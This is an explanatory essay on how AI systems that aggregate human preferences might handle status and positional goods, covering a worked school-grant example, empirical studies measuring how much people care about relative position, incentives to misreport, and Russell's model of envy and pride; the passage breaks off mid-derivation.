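# How AI systems that aggregate human preferences should treat status and positional goods

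## The problem and the concepts it needs

Some AI systems choose what to do by preference aggregation, which means using a rule to turn many people's preferences into one ranking, score or decision. Elections are a familiar example, and social choice theory is the branch of mathematics and economics that studies such rules. Aggregation is particularly difficult for positional goods, whose value to their owner depends at least partly on how they compare with what others have. When one person moves up, someone else moves down. People also seem to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, so a system that adds up everyone's feelings about rank may rate almost any change as bad.

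### One grant, three answers

Suppose an AI system decides how to spend a one-off grant on a city's two schools, Hill and Ward, which are the same size. Parents have long regarded Hill as the better school, and they value a place there partly because they see it as better than Ward. The invented figures below represent how much an average pupil benefits from attending each school, leaving out any comparison with pupils elsewhere. The same amount of money would help pupils less at Hill, which already has good laboratories.

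| Who gets the grant | Hill | Ward | Total | Which school is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the present) | 8 | 4 | 12 | Hill, by 4 |
| Hill | 10 | 4 | 14 | Hill, by 6 |
| Half each | 9 | 9 | 18 | Neither |
| Ward | 8 | 11 | 19 | Ward, by 3 |

A system that protects existing ranks gives the grant to Hill, because no other way of spending it keeps Hill ahead. A system that aims to reduce differences in rank splits the grant. A system that ignores rank gives everything to Ward, where the money does the most good. Hill's pupils then learn as much as before, but their families have lost something they cared about. Much of the argument over status and AI is about whether a system should count that loss, and how heavily.

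This problem arose in San Francisco, where the school district introduced a matching algorithm in 2011. Robertson and Salehi (2020) examined it in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* The algorithm involved no machine learning, but it did aggregate preferences. Families ranked as many of the district's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and the algorithm was designed to satisfy those rankings as fully as the number of seats allowed. If a school had too few seats, it offered them by priority category and then by lottery. White, well-off parents told the researchers that their peers strongly preferred a small group of schools with a reputation as the "best", which were often the schools with more white, well-off pupils. When the district tried to widen access, advantaged families set on one heavily over-demanded school resisted. In 2018 the school board voted to redesign the system.

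None of this proves that San Francisco parents wanted to be above other parents, since they may have wanted good teaching. A ranked list shows the district which schools a family prefers but, as Robertson and Salehi point out, gives the family no way to explain why.

### Three kinds of system that aggregate preferences

Language models are the most widely used example. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, paid raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a scoring function, the reward model, to those choices, then train the language model to give high-scoring answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that this procedure treats disagreement between raters as noise around a shared truth. When raters actually want different things, fitting one score to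 all of them settles the conflict by a rule that resembles an eighteenth-century voting method. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls such training pipelines "at their core, preference aggregation systems".

Status affects ratings indirectly. The rater and the user may both like an answer that helps the user outshine a colleague at work, but the colleague who falls behind has no input into the score.

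Aggregation is easy to see in systems that allocate money or places. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes one in Winterthur, Switzerland, where 38 residents considered 121 proposals for cultural projects and an algorithm distributed CHF 378,901 among 43 of them. The algorithm builds on a rule that gives every voter an equal share of a virtual budget. A project is affordable when its supporters can jointly cover its cost, each paying in proportion to how much they value it, up to what they have left. The algorithm buys the project with the lowest price per unit of value, deducts the payments, and repeats until no project is affordable. In Winterthur, groups that judged proposals against eight agreed aims also held virtual money. Such a grant is presumably worth more than its cash value, because being one of 43 chosen from 121 is a distinction that would vanish if all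 121 received grants.

In the WeBuildAI framework of Lee, Psomas and Procaccia (2019), which was applied to distributing donated food, each participant helps build a computer model of their own views, and the model votes for them.

An allocating system can also end up with a policy on inequality that nobody wrote into it. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained an AI to win votes. Groups of four played an investment game in which one player received 10 coins a round and the other three received equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. Players chose how much to put into a common fund, the fund grew by a factor of 1.6, and a redistribution rule shared it out. The AI designed its rule by practising on simulated players that imitated human ones, and real players then chose between that rule and its rivals. It took 66.2% of the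 votes against equal division, 60.8% against paying people in proportion to what they put in, and 54.5% against paying them according to the fraction of their own coins they put in. (Against that last rival its advantage disappeared when the starting positions were most unequal.)

The winning rule narrowed the initial gap between rich and poor players, and paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. In the unequal games, three of the four players started with fewer coins than the fourth, so they could have voted for this rule because they wanted more coins rather than because they disliked the gap.

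The third kind of system is a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues for a machine whose "only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences", which starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, explains the idea through the assistance game. In its simplest form, a human and a robot act together. The robot's job is to bring about what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The robot begins with a probability for each thing the human might want and revises those probabilities as it watches the human.

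Status is harder to keep out of this design than out of the others. A grant algorithm uses ballots about grants, but a machine that learns from behaviour in general would have data on people buying watches, comparing salaries and moving house to be near Hill School, and it would have to infer what that behaviour was evidence of.

### Rank, loss and the starting point

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that the rich spend conspicuously to display their standing. Fred Hirsch later coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) to explain why economic growth could not give everybody what the middle class already had. He used it broadly, for anything that is in fixed supply or spoiled by crowding, including a house in quiet countryside. Later economists, including Robert Frank, kept it for goods that people value because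 of how they compare with what others have, and this narrower sense is the one that matters for adding up preferences. For example, a university degree helps its holder less in the job market once every other applicant has one. The definition includes the words "at least partly" because few goods are purely positional, and a degree may also have taught its holder some chemistry.

Status is how highly others regard a person compared with other people. A surgeon whom colleagues always consult first has high status in the hospital, whatever the surgeon's salary.

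An externality is a cost or benefit that one person's action brings to others who had no part in the decision, as when smoke from a factory dirties the neighbours' washing. A positional externality is a cost imposed on people when someone else's effort pushes them down a ranking. In the medieval Tuscan town of San Gimignano, leading families built dozens of towers to show off their power, and each taller tower made the ones around it less impressive. If every family adds ten metres, the ranking stays the same, even though they have all paid for the extra height.

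Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The loss weight, λ (lambda), is the number that multiplies a loss before it is compared with a gain. Someone who minds losing £20 as much as they would enjoy finding £40 has a λ of 2, and someone with no loss aversion has a λ of 1.

We measure gains and losses from a baseline, or reference point. A salary of £50,000 is a gain to an employee who counts from last year's £45,000 and a loss to one who counts from a promised £55,000. The present is a natural baseline, but others are possible. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an AI system serves each person relative to what that person would get if the system chose at random between the two options in front of it. The paper applies this measure to decisions about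 kidneys and donated food, among others.

Status-quo bias is favouring an arrangement only because it is the present one. "Status" here does not mean social standing. A firm shows this bias if it reserves the corner office for its longest-serving partner and its only reason is that it always has.

Weighting losses more heavily than gains can make a system favor whichever ranking it starts from, even when neither ranking is better. Suppose two people in adjacent places swap, each step up is worth 1, and losses are multiplied by λ = 2. The person who rises gains 1 and the person who falls loses 2, so the swap scores −1. If the system had started from the other order, the reverse swap would also score −1.

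### What people want when they want status

"Status concern" runs together at least three wishes, and they make very different demands on a system that is trying to satisfy everybody.

People often care about rank because of the benefits that come with it. A place at Hill brings better laboratories and perhaps a better chance at university. A family that wants Hill for these benefits would be just as happy with Ward if Ward offered them. The family wants ordinary benefits that happen to be attached to a position, and a system can sometimes meet that demand by producing more of them. The grant in the example could buy Ward its own laboratories, but it could not give everyone a better chance at a university with a fixed number of places, because applicants compete with each other for those places.

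Some parents want a different good, esteem, which means that other people think well of them and of their child. One person may be able to gain esteem without another losing it, because people can admire one neighbour's piano playing and another's cooking. A town can have many such rankings, and its residents can take more pride in some than in others. But people have limited attention, and a distinction does little to set anyone apart if everybody has it.

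People can also want to be above someone else. Envy here means unhappiness at having less than another person, and pride means happiness at having more. A parent with this wish wants Hill to be ahead of Ward, and would be disappointed if Ward caught up, even if nothing at Hill had changed. Extra production cannot satisfy this wish for everyone, because someone has to be below.

A thought experiment helps to separate the three wishes. Suppose Ward offered the same teaching and the same prospects as Hill. A family that no longer minded which school it got was after the benefits. If the family still minded, suppose also that nobody would ever find out which school the child attended. A preference that survives both changes looks like a wish to be above others. Real choices rarely separate the wishes this neatly, and a family could easily hold all three at once without being able to say how much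 each one matters.

The distinction also affects what a system should count as own welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes apart from any comparison with others. Own welfare clearly includes better teaching and excludes the pleasure of being ahead. Esteem is harder to classify, because a life without anyone's respect seems to go badly even if nobody compares it with other lives.

### Preserve, level and ignore

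It is now possible to define the three policies exactly. Write W for the total of everyone's own welfare, D for the number of pairs in which the one now ahead would lose the lead, and G for the total of the gaps between them. In the two-school example there is only one pair. A system can then score each option as

score = W − αD − βG

where α (alpha) and β (beta) are weights of zero or more.

Preserving means setting α above zero and leaving β at zero, so that the system penalizes any option that overturns the existing order. The strictest version forbids such options. The policy protects the order but not the gaps between positions, though a stronger variant could also guarantee Hill its four-point lead.

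Leveling means setting β positive and α to zero, so the system penalizes every point of difference, whoever is ahead.

To ignore is to set both weights to zero and go by own welfare alone.

With the invented figures for Hill and Ward, levelling needs only a small weight on the gap. The split wins once each point of gap counts as a loss of more than a third of a point of welfare. Preserving Hill's lead takes an α above 5, because the city has to choose a total of 14 over one of 19. Different figures would give different thresholds, but the calculation shows what the city would give up under each policy.

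"Ignore" is the easiest of the three to misread. It means giving no weight in the sum. Ranks can still change under it, and in the example it is the policy that puts Ward on top. The benefits that come with rank still count, because better laboratories add to own welfare whichever school has them.

A designer can also adopt this policy without noticing. In the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, each person's utility is a weighted sum of the features that describe an outcome. If none of those features describes who ranks above whom, rank has no explicit weight, even if nobody meant to leave it out. The weights on features correlated with rank, such as a school's reputation, may still capture some of people's concern for it.

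### How the question reached AI

Phil Goetz raised the problem in 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI safety. He contrasted an AI that tries to give people things they value for their own properties with one that tries to give them superiority over others, and argued that the second task is impossible. The discussion that followed included an early version of preserving, in which the AI would leave the existing ranking alone and satisfy everyone's other goals as far as it could.

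Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) gives a simple model of how envy and pride enter a sum of preferences. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) raises a broader worry that includes status. People have preferences about how others behave, and some people want others to fail. An AI that automatically counted all such preferences could restrict the freedom or happiness of the people they are about.

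In 2022 Russell listed "relative preferences and positional goods" among the open issues of social aggregation, the problem of how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. The list also included the preferences of evil individuals and the difficulty of comparing preferences between people. Most of the relevant thinking predates such machines, and the accompanying note refers readers to Veblen, Hirsch, the economists John Harsanyi and Amartya Sen, and the philosopher Robert Nozick.

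A designer's decisions come in a rough order, because the later ones depend on the earlier. It makes sense to start by measuring how much people care about relative position, because if they hardly care, the other decisions matter little. The designer then has to work out how to add up preferences that depend on one another, and decide which status preferences morally deserve to be counted at all. For those that do, the next questions are how much extra weight a loss of rank should carry and what baseline to measure it from. The designer can then choose whether to preserve, level or ignore differences in status, build that choice into a working system, and test whether the system follows it.

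## Measuring how far people care about relative position

The city deciding between Hill and Ward needs a figure for how much families care that one school is ahead of the other. Economists usually express this as the degree of positionality, the share of the benefit from an extra unit of a good that comes from having more than other people. A pay rise may please an employee both for what the money buys and for putting them ahead of colleagues. If getting ahead accounts for a third of the benefit, the employee's degree of positionality for income is one third.

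### The formula and a worked case

Write Y for what a person has, R for the average among the people they compare themselves with, and θ (theta) for the degree of positionality. In the simple version that Akay, Karabulut and Terzioğlu (2019), in *Standing in Others' Shoes*, use,

utility = (1 − θ)Y + θ(Y − R)

The first term is the absolute part and the second is the relative part. Other people's holdings make no difference when θ = 0, and only the gap matters when θ = 1.

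Multiplying out simplifies this to Y − θR. Suppose θ is 0.4. A £100 rise for one person alone is worth the full £100 to them. If everyone in the comparison group gets the same rise, it is worth only £60 to each, because the other £40 depended on getting ahead of the others.

To estimate θ, researchers look for the point at which someone would give up absolute income for a better relative position. Akay and colleagues asked people to choose a society for an imagined future grandchild. In Society A the grandchild earns 2,000 Turkish lira a month and other people average 2,500. In Society B the grandchild earns 1,800 and other people average 1,500. For a person who finds the two equally good,

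θ = (2,000 − 1,800) / (2,500 − 1,500) = 0.20

The numerator is the income the grandchild gives up in B, and the denominator is how much lower everyone else's income is there. Anyone who prefers B has a θ above 0.20.

The formula is convenient, but it makes two strong assumptions: that people compare themselves with an average, and that being a pound below the average hurts exactly as much as being a pound above it pleases. The evidence casts some doubt on both.

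### Choices between imaginary societies

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway put choices of this kind to 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health. In one world, the respondent earned $50,000 a year and others earned $25,000. In the other, the respondent earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, even though their real income would be half as high there.

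The formula gives a threshold of only (100 − 50) / (200 − 25), or 0.29, so choosing the poorer world doesn't require an extreme preference. Someone who gets over 70% of the benefit of income from what it buys could still choose it, because others' incomes differ so much between the two worlds.

A single question also shows only whether a person's θ is above or below one threshold. Akay and colleagues therefore asked 307 people a series of questions with different thresholds. For income, 61% chose the positional society at a threshold of 0.25, 52% at 0.50 and 43% at 0.75. If everyone's θ is between 0 and 1, the average must be between 0.39 and 0.64.

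The average is misleading, though. On these figures about 39% of respondents had a θ below a quarter, 43% had one above three quarters, and fewer than a fifth were in between. A system that gave everybody a θ of 0.5 would misdescribe most of them. (Some of the clustering may come from people who picked a principle at the first question and stuck to it.)

Another problem with offering two societies is that somebody who dislikes inequality may reject the one where others are far richer without wanting to be on top. Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002), in *Measuring future grandparents' preferences for equality and relative standing*, found that people choosing between hypothetical societies were both fairly averse to inequality and strongly concerned about relative income, so the two motives need separating. Mageli (2021), in *Levels and Subjects*, offered 1,119 Americans a third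 society, in which everyone, including the respondent, has the lower amount. All of Mageli's questions have the same threshold of one third, which makes the goods comparable.

| Good | Most in absolute terms | More than others | Same as others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the SAT, a US university entrance test | 27% | 55% | 19% |
| Income | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| Paid holiday | 42% | 25% | 34% |
| Size of house | 37% | 25% | 38% |
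| Size of apartment | 47% | 22% | 31% |

A quarter of respondents chose equality for income, and well over a third did for houses. A survey that offered only the absolute and positional answers would have forced these people to pick one, and any who picked the positional answer would have looked like status-seekers.

### Which goods are more positional

Solnick and Hemenway found that concern about position was strongest for attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and weakest for holidays. In Akay and colleagues' survey, 56% of choices about a luxury car were positional, compared with 52% for income and 39% for weekly working hours, averaged over the three thresholds.

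Mageli's figures only partly fit the usual summary that visible goods and personal qualities are more positional than leisure. Holidays come out much less positional than income, but houses, though highly visible, come out level with holidays. Some people whom earlier surveys would have counted as positional about houses may have chosen the equal option instead.

Test scores top the table because universities use them to rank applicants, and vanity has little to do with it. A score of 1,300 against an average of 1,200 is worth more than a score of 1,400 against an average of 1,500. A parent who wants Hill to stay ahead of Ward may be reasoning the same way.

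Giving each person a single "status" setting and applying it to everything would also be a mistake. Akay and colleagues measured empathy with a standard questionnaire and split respondents at the median. The more empathetic half were more positional about income (58% of choices, against 45%) and less positional about working hours (35% against 45%). The researchers suggest that empathetic people feel others' pleasures more keenly, which makes them want the same, and are less willing to gain from others' hardship.

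### Neighbours, colleagues and tax records

People answering surveys about imaginary societies have nothing at stake. Another approach is to see whether people are actually less happy when those around them earn more. Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched Americans' reports of their own well-being to average earnings in their area and found that, at a given income, people with higher-earning neighbours were less happy. The data followed the same individuals over time, which helped rule out the explanation that less happy people move to richer places.

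*Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (Ifcher, Zarghamee and Graham, 2016) reviews this literature and reports that the loss associated with richer neighbours was about as large as the gain associated with a higher income of one's own. Taken literally, that puts θ near 1, far above the range that the answers in Akay and colleagues' study allow for the average, and general growth would make nobody happier. It seems more likely that the two methods measure partly different things.

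In *Inequality at Work* (2012), David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez told a random subset of University of California employees about a new website that listed the pay of everyone at the university, then surveyed both those they had told and those they had not. Among employees paid less than the median for their unit and occupation, the message lowered satisfaction with their pay and jobs and made them more likely to say they would look for a new job. It had no detectable effect on those paid above the median. Because the recipients were chosen at random, differences in personality or neighbourhood cannot explain the result.

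Norway provided a larger, unplanned test in 2001, when its tax records, which had long been public, became easy to search online and anyone could look up a neighbour's income from home. Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to compare richer and poorer Norwegians before and after the change. The gap in happiness between them grew by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. Incomes had not suddenly moved apart, but people could now find out more easily where they and others stood.

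A wider gap does not show how much of the change came from the poor feeling worse and how much came from the rich feeling better. It also does not directly give a value for θ, because Norwegians already knew something about each other's incomes before 2001.

*Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, using Gallup World Poll data on more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. Within a single country, income and income rank are almost perfectly correlated (0.97 on average), so it is very hard to tell which one matters. Pooling countries helps because the same income can put a person near the top in one country and near the bottom in another. When the model included both measures, being at the top of the national ranking rather than the bottom was associated with a life rating 0.97 points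 higher on a scale from 0 to 10, while absolute income had no statistically significant association with life ratings. *A test of the predictive validity of relative versus absolute income* similarly found in US data that relative income predicted health and well-being, and absolute income did not.

Money may matter for more than rank. When Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues left out country-level controls such as health spending, absolute income became significant again, probably because it stood in for the services and infrastructure that benefit people in richer countries. When they adjusted income for household size, rank was no longer significant. They suggest that people compare visible, unadjusted incomes, which is plausible, but a result that depends on whether income is adjusted deserves some caution.

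### Paying for a platinum card

Happiness surveys don't show whether people would pay for position. *Status Goods* (Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with an Indonesian bank that sold platinum credit cards to well-off customers. The bank offered some customers the platinum card and others the same benefits on a plain card. About 21% accepted the platinum offer and 14% accepted the plain one. The difference of seven percentage points looks like demand for the card's prestige.

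A second experiment tested something closer to a positional externality. Customers who already had a platinum card became more interested in a still more exclusive one after learning that the bank had relaxed the entry requirement for platinum. The change let more people get a platinum card but did not affect how existing cards worked.

This design uses real choices and has a good control group, but it covers only one product and one bank's prosperous customers. It also measures how many people want prestige at the going price, not θ.

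### Whom people compare themselves with, and in which direction

The comparison group in these studies ranges from coworkers to the whole nation. Card and colleagues found their effect by comparing employees with others in the same unit and occupation. Luttmer compared people with others in their area, which averaged about 150,000 people, and found a stronger effect for those who socialized more with their neighbours. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues used the national ranking and note that this may understate the effect if people mostly compare themselves with those nearby. For the two schools, the relevant comparison could be with the other school, parents at the same school gate or a cousin's children in another city, and each choice of R could give a different θ.

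Researchers also disagree about whether people compare themselves with an average or by rank. If someone earns $20,000 while two others earn $30,000 and $40,000, and the others' pay rises to $40,000 and $50,000, the gap grows but the person is still third. When Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues compared models, one that counted how many people were above and below a person fitted best in 79 of the 88 countries they could test in the latest survey. Card and colleagues also found that pay rank mattered more than pay levels. On this evidence, a policy that narrowed gaps without changing anyone's rank would do little for people's feelings about position.

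In the University of California experiment, only the lower-paid reacted, which indicates that being below others hurts much more than being above them pleases. The global data are much less clear. Comparisons with higher earners carried 1.55 times the weight of comparisons with lower earners on average, but in 55 of 88 countries the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from equal weights, and it varied inconsistently between survey years. An asymmetry would matter a great deal when preferences are added up, because envy would then outweigh pride. Such an asymmetry differs from aversion to losing rank, since a person can mind being at the bottom without ever having ranked higher.

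### Other explanations for the same findings

A happiness survey cannot easily separate rank from the material benefits that come with it. Ifcher and colleagues list four ways in which neighbours' income might affect a person. Rich neighbours pay for good schools and parks, they push up rents, and their success may indicate what the person can expect to earn. Only the fourth way is a direct feeling about the neighbours' income, whether envy or goodwill.

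A study using US data found that people with a given income reported higher well-being when the typical income in their ZIP code (about 7,500 residents on average) was higher, but lower well-being when the typical income in their metropolitan area (about 850,000 residents) was higher. The negative association disappeared or turned positive after controlling for measures of public goods, living costs and expectations. Much of what looked like envy of people in the wider region may therefore have been an effect of housing prices. Luttmer controlled for local house prices, which partly addresses this objection, but not for every other advantage or disadvantage of living near rich people.

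Other people's success can also give people hope for their own prospects. Albert Hirschman and Michael Rothschild called this the tunnel effect, after drivers stuck in a tunnel who take heart when the next lane starts to move. Ifcher and colleagues cite work by Claudia Senik in which people in the United States and in the transition economies of eastern Europe were happier when typical earnings in their occupation were higher, while people in western Europe were less happy. If hope and envy push in opposite directions, a survey may find no effect even when people feel a good deal of both.

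The pay experiment has a similar problem. An employee who discovers that colleagues earn more has learned that the university could afford to pay more, and perhaps that it does not value their work. That is a sensible reason to look for another job, even for someone who doesn't care about rank. The platinum card study comes closest to removing material benefits, though a waiter may still give the cardholder a better table.

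Surveys about imaginary societies avoid some of these confounds by stipulation. Mageli told respondents that prices and purchasing power were the same in every option. But respondents used to real housing markets may find this hard to imagine, because when houses near good schools are scarce, who gets them depends on relative income.

### When the answer affects the outcome

So far nobody has had much reason to lie, but that changes once a system uses people's answers to allocate something. Suppose the city asks Hill's families how many points of welfare they would lose if Hill lost its lead, and subtracts their answer from the total for any option that ends the lead. Their true loss is 2 points. Before the subtraction, the totals are 14 for Hill, 18 for the split and 19 for Ward. If the families answer honestly, the totals become 14, 16 and 17, and Ward gets the grant. If they say 6, the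 totals become 14, 12 and 13, and Hill gets it.

The families gain from overstating their concern for rank even if they care nothing about status, because it wins Hill better laboratories and gives its pupils 10 points of benefit rather than 8. The overstatement is hard to detect, since nobody else can observe how much a family cares about rank.

Better wording will not fix this. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, where people may have any ranking of three or more possible outcomes, every voting rule that leaves nothing to chance and never lets anyone gain by lying makes one voter a dictator. Payments can avoid this problem. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each party pays for the loss that its answer causes to everybody else. If the grant goes to Hill instead of Ward, Ward's pupils get 4 points instead of 11, so Hill's families must pay 7. They truly gain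 only 4, with 2 from the extra benefit and 2 from the value they place on the lead, so they would rather tell the truth.

A public school system is unlikely to charge families in this way, and if it did, a charge that deterred a poor family would hardly deter a rich one. An easier precaution is to estimate θ from people whom the decision does not affect, such as parents in a similar city. Hill's families then cannot change the estimate by exaggerating, but the city has to assume that its own parents resemble the parents surveyed.

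Shame, by contrast, leads people to understate how much they care about relative position, because envy is unattractive to admit. Mageli suggests that people may find it easier to give a positional answer on a grandchild's behalf. In that survey, choosing for a grandchild raised the chance of a positional answer by 6.5 percentage points for income and 5.7 for houses, but made no significant difference for test scores, apartments or holidays. The bias from shame therefore looks modest. Surveys without stakes can't show how much people exaggerate when a grant depends on their answers.

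### Whether the quantity is stable

A country-level estimate of θ from this year is moderately safe to use next year. The strength of the link between income rank and life evaluation in one survey year had a correlation of 0.75 with its strength the next year, but only 0.39 with its strength a decade later. Those figures describe national averages, and individuals could vary far more.

The link also varies greatly between countries. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues estimate that it is 80% weaker in the countries with the highest civic engagement (volunteering and helping strangers) than in those with the lowest, and about three times as strong in the most materialistic countries as in the least. These are correlations, so a volunteering drive might not make anyone care less about income. But Bursztyn and colleagues found suggestive experimental evidence that raising people's self-esteem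 reduced their demand for the platinum card, which implies that the desire for status depends at least partly on circumstances.

In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers tried to produce such an appetite from scratch. They used 50 software agents, each a language model playing a Los Angeles resident with an invented life history. Over five simulated days, the agents bid for food, gadgets, clothes and accessories in a market. In one condition, each agent also went on a first date every day. It received a description of one thing its partner was wearing, and the two then talked for 80 turns. In the control condition, the agents only traded.

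With dates, 35% of purchases were luxury goods, compared with 21% without. Luxury goods also drew 31% of bids, compared with 12%. In one run, the price of a Beanie Baby toy rose from $9 to $200 by the fifth day.

Cross and colleagues repeated the experiment with invented brands, in case the language model had just absorbed the idea that Rolex and Chanel are prestigious. They found a smaller but similar difference, 29% of purchases against 18%. They also tested whether agents wanted luxury goods because the price was high. When they fixed prices at their starting level, luxury purchases rose to 48%, so rising prices had evidently been reducing demand rather than creating it.

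It is uncertain how far these results apply to people. All the agents ran on one fairly small model, Gemma 3 27B, and the researchers acknowledge that such models give less varied answers than people and carry biases from their training data. The invented brands had no reputation, but their advertisements resembled those for real luxuries. More importantly, the agents may have been copying one another. An agent that buys a handbag after seeing one on a date may want what others have, rather than more than others have. The researchers did not offer the agents the choice between societies that would distinguish these two motives.

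Still, the experiment suggests that status preferences should not be treated as a fixed input. The agents' demand for luxuries depended on whether they could see and discuss each other's purchases, and the Norwegian records suggest that visibility matters to people as well. A system that publishes who received which grant may strengthen the concern for status it set out to measure. When designers train allocation rules on simulated people, as Koster and colleagues did for their investment game, the simulated people's status preferences could also depend on whether they ever meet.

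### Cheap production and spending on status

AI may also change how much is at stake. The argument is that once machines make most things very cheaply, people will spend less on those things and more on what machines cannot multiply, including position. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect part of human work to move into an economy "where value is anchored in status, human connection, and coordination". Status is only one of the scarce things they list, and they put far more emphasis on checking machines' work and taking responsibility for it.

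Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, works out when the first half of the argument holds. The model has a good that machines produce, a good in fixed supply such as well-located land, and a general resource that people can consume directly or turn into the machine-made good. When everyone gives the fixed good the same importance relative to the general resource,

spending on the fixed good = k × (total resource − resource used for machine-made goods)

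where k is that relative importance. Suppose the total is 100, k is 0.5, and machine-made goods take up 40. Spending on the fixed good is then 30. Now let AI halve the cost of machine-made goods. If people buy the same quantity as before, those goods take up only 20, and spending on the fixed good rises to 40. If people buy twice as much, nothing changes. If they buy three times as much, machine-made goods take up 60, and spending on the fixed good falls to 20.

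So cheap production is not enough unless people's demand for cheap goods is also satisfied quickly enough that their total spending on them falls. That seems likely for goods like chairs, since few people want ten times as many, but doubtful for goods like computing, where demand has so far grown enormously as prices fell.

Even when the condition holds, the result is about goods in fixed supply, not all of which are strictly status goods. Song leaves positional externalities out of the model and notes that they could cause additional losses. For the result to imply a rising share of spending on status, people would have to use what they save to compete for rank, rather than for sea views or time with friends. Nobody has yet measured whether they do. A designer can reasonably plan for θ to matter more in a richer economy, but should not build in a rising figure in advance.

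### A short measurement procedure

When a system allocates something people may value for its rank, such as the grant to Hill and Ward, the evidence supports doing the work in roughly this order.

1. Name the good and the comparison group. "School quality compared with the other school" and "school quality compared with the national average" need separate estimates.
2. Offer choices at several thresholds, say 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and include an equal option. Record how the answers are spread as well as their average.
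3. Turn the earlier thought experiment into survey questions, with equal benefits at both schools for some respondents and secrecy as well for others. A fall in positional answers shows how much of the concern was about benefits or esteem.
4. Ask people who have nothing to gain from the answer, and compare them with similar people who do. Treat a large difference as a sign of exaggeration.
5. Check the stated answers against behaviour. The city could show a random half of parents in another district the league table, then see whether satisfaction changes among families at the lower-ranked schools, at the higher-ranked ones or at both.
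6. Carry the result forward as a range, and find out whether the decision changes within it. If Ward gets the grant at every plausible θ, more precision is a waste of money.
7. Measure again after the system has been running for a while, particularly if it publishes its decisions.

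## Adding up preferences that depend on rank

Suppose three people care only about their places in one ranking. First place is worth 2 to whoever holds it, second place 1 and last place 0. They can finish in six orders, and the values total 3 in each, so adding up their preferences gives no reason to choose one order over another.

Now suppose each of them spends 1 unit of money or effort trying to climb, and the order stays the same. The ranking is still worth 3, but they have spent 3 on it, so the total falls to 0. The person in first place now has 1 instead of 2, but would do worse by stopping alone, because they would drop to last. The person in last place would do better to give up, and probably competes only because nobody knows at the start who will finish where.

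The same numbers illustrate a positional externality. If only the person in last place competes, and spending 1 unit is enough to reach the top, that person gains 2 from the higher rank, for a net gain of 1. The other two each drop a place and lose 1. The total falls by 1, but the climber has no reason to take the others' losses into account.

This arithmetic is the basis of Phil Goetz's argument that an AI cannot make everyone superior to others. Goetz also rejected two ways around the problem. An AI could persuade people to want something else, but it would then be changing the goals it was supposed to serve. Or it could give everyone the feeling of high status without anyone having low status. Goetz thought this would destroy what people valued, because they want to be above others, not just to feel that they are.

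Goetz is right that nobody can satisfy all these people completely, but a system can still choose among the options. Aggregation rules are meant for cases where people can't all have what they want. When rank adds 3 to every option, it doesn't affect the comparison, so the choice depends only on people's own welfare.

The problem is harder when rank adds more to the total under some options than under others. Suppose one of the three, Ann, cares twice as much about rank as the others, so first, second and third place are worth 4, 2 and 0 to her. The total is then 5 if Ann is first and 3 if she is last. A system that maximizes the total would put Ann first because she cares most about rank.

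### Russell's model of two people

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, gives a version of the problem that includes own welfare as well as status. A robot tries to maximize the combined utility of two people, Alice and Bob, where a person's utility covers everything they care about, including each other. Write w for own welfare. Alice's utility is

U(Alice) = w(Alice) + C × w(Bob) − E × [w(Bob) − w(Alice)] + P × [w(Alice) − w(Bob)]

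C is the caring factor, which is how much Alice values a unit of Bob's welfare. E and P are the strengths of her envy and pride, both of which depend on the gap between them. Collecting the terms gives

U(Alice) = (1 + E + P) × w(Alice) + (C − E − P) × w(Bob)

Envy and pride both make Alice put more weight on her own welfare and less on Bob's. If together they exceed her caring factor, she is better off when Bob's welfare falls, even if her own welfare stays the same. Russell points out that they work much like sadism, although the motive is different.

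Caring and envy can also cancel out in a person's choices. If Alice has a caring factor of 0.5 and a combined envy and pride of 0.5, her weight on Bob's welfare is zero, and she would make the same choices as someone who never thought about Bob. This complicates Russell's tentative proposal that a machine should give envy and pride little or no weight, because the machine would first have to detect them.

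Envy and pride always appear together in this formula, so S can stand for their sum. Bob's utility has the same form as Alice's, and adding the two gives

weight on Alice's welfare = 1 + S(Alice) − S(Bob) + C(Bob)

weight on Bob's welfare = 1 + S(Bob) − S(Alice) + C(Alice)

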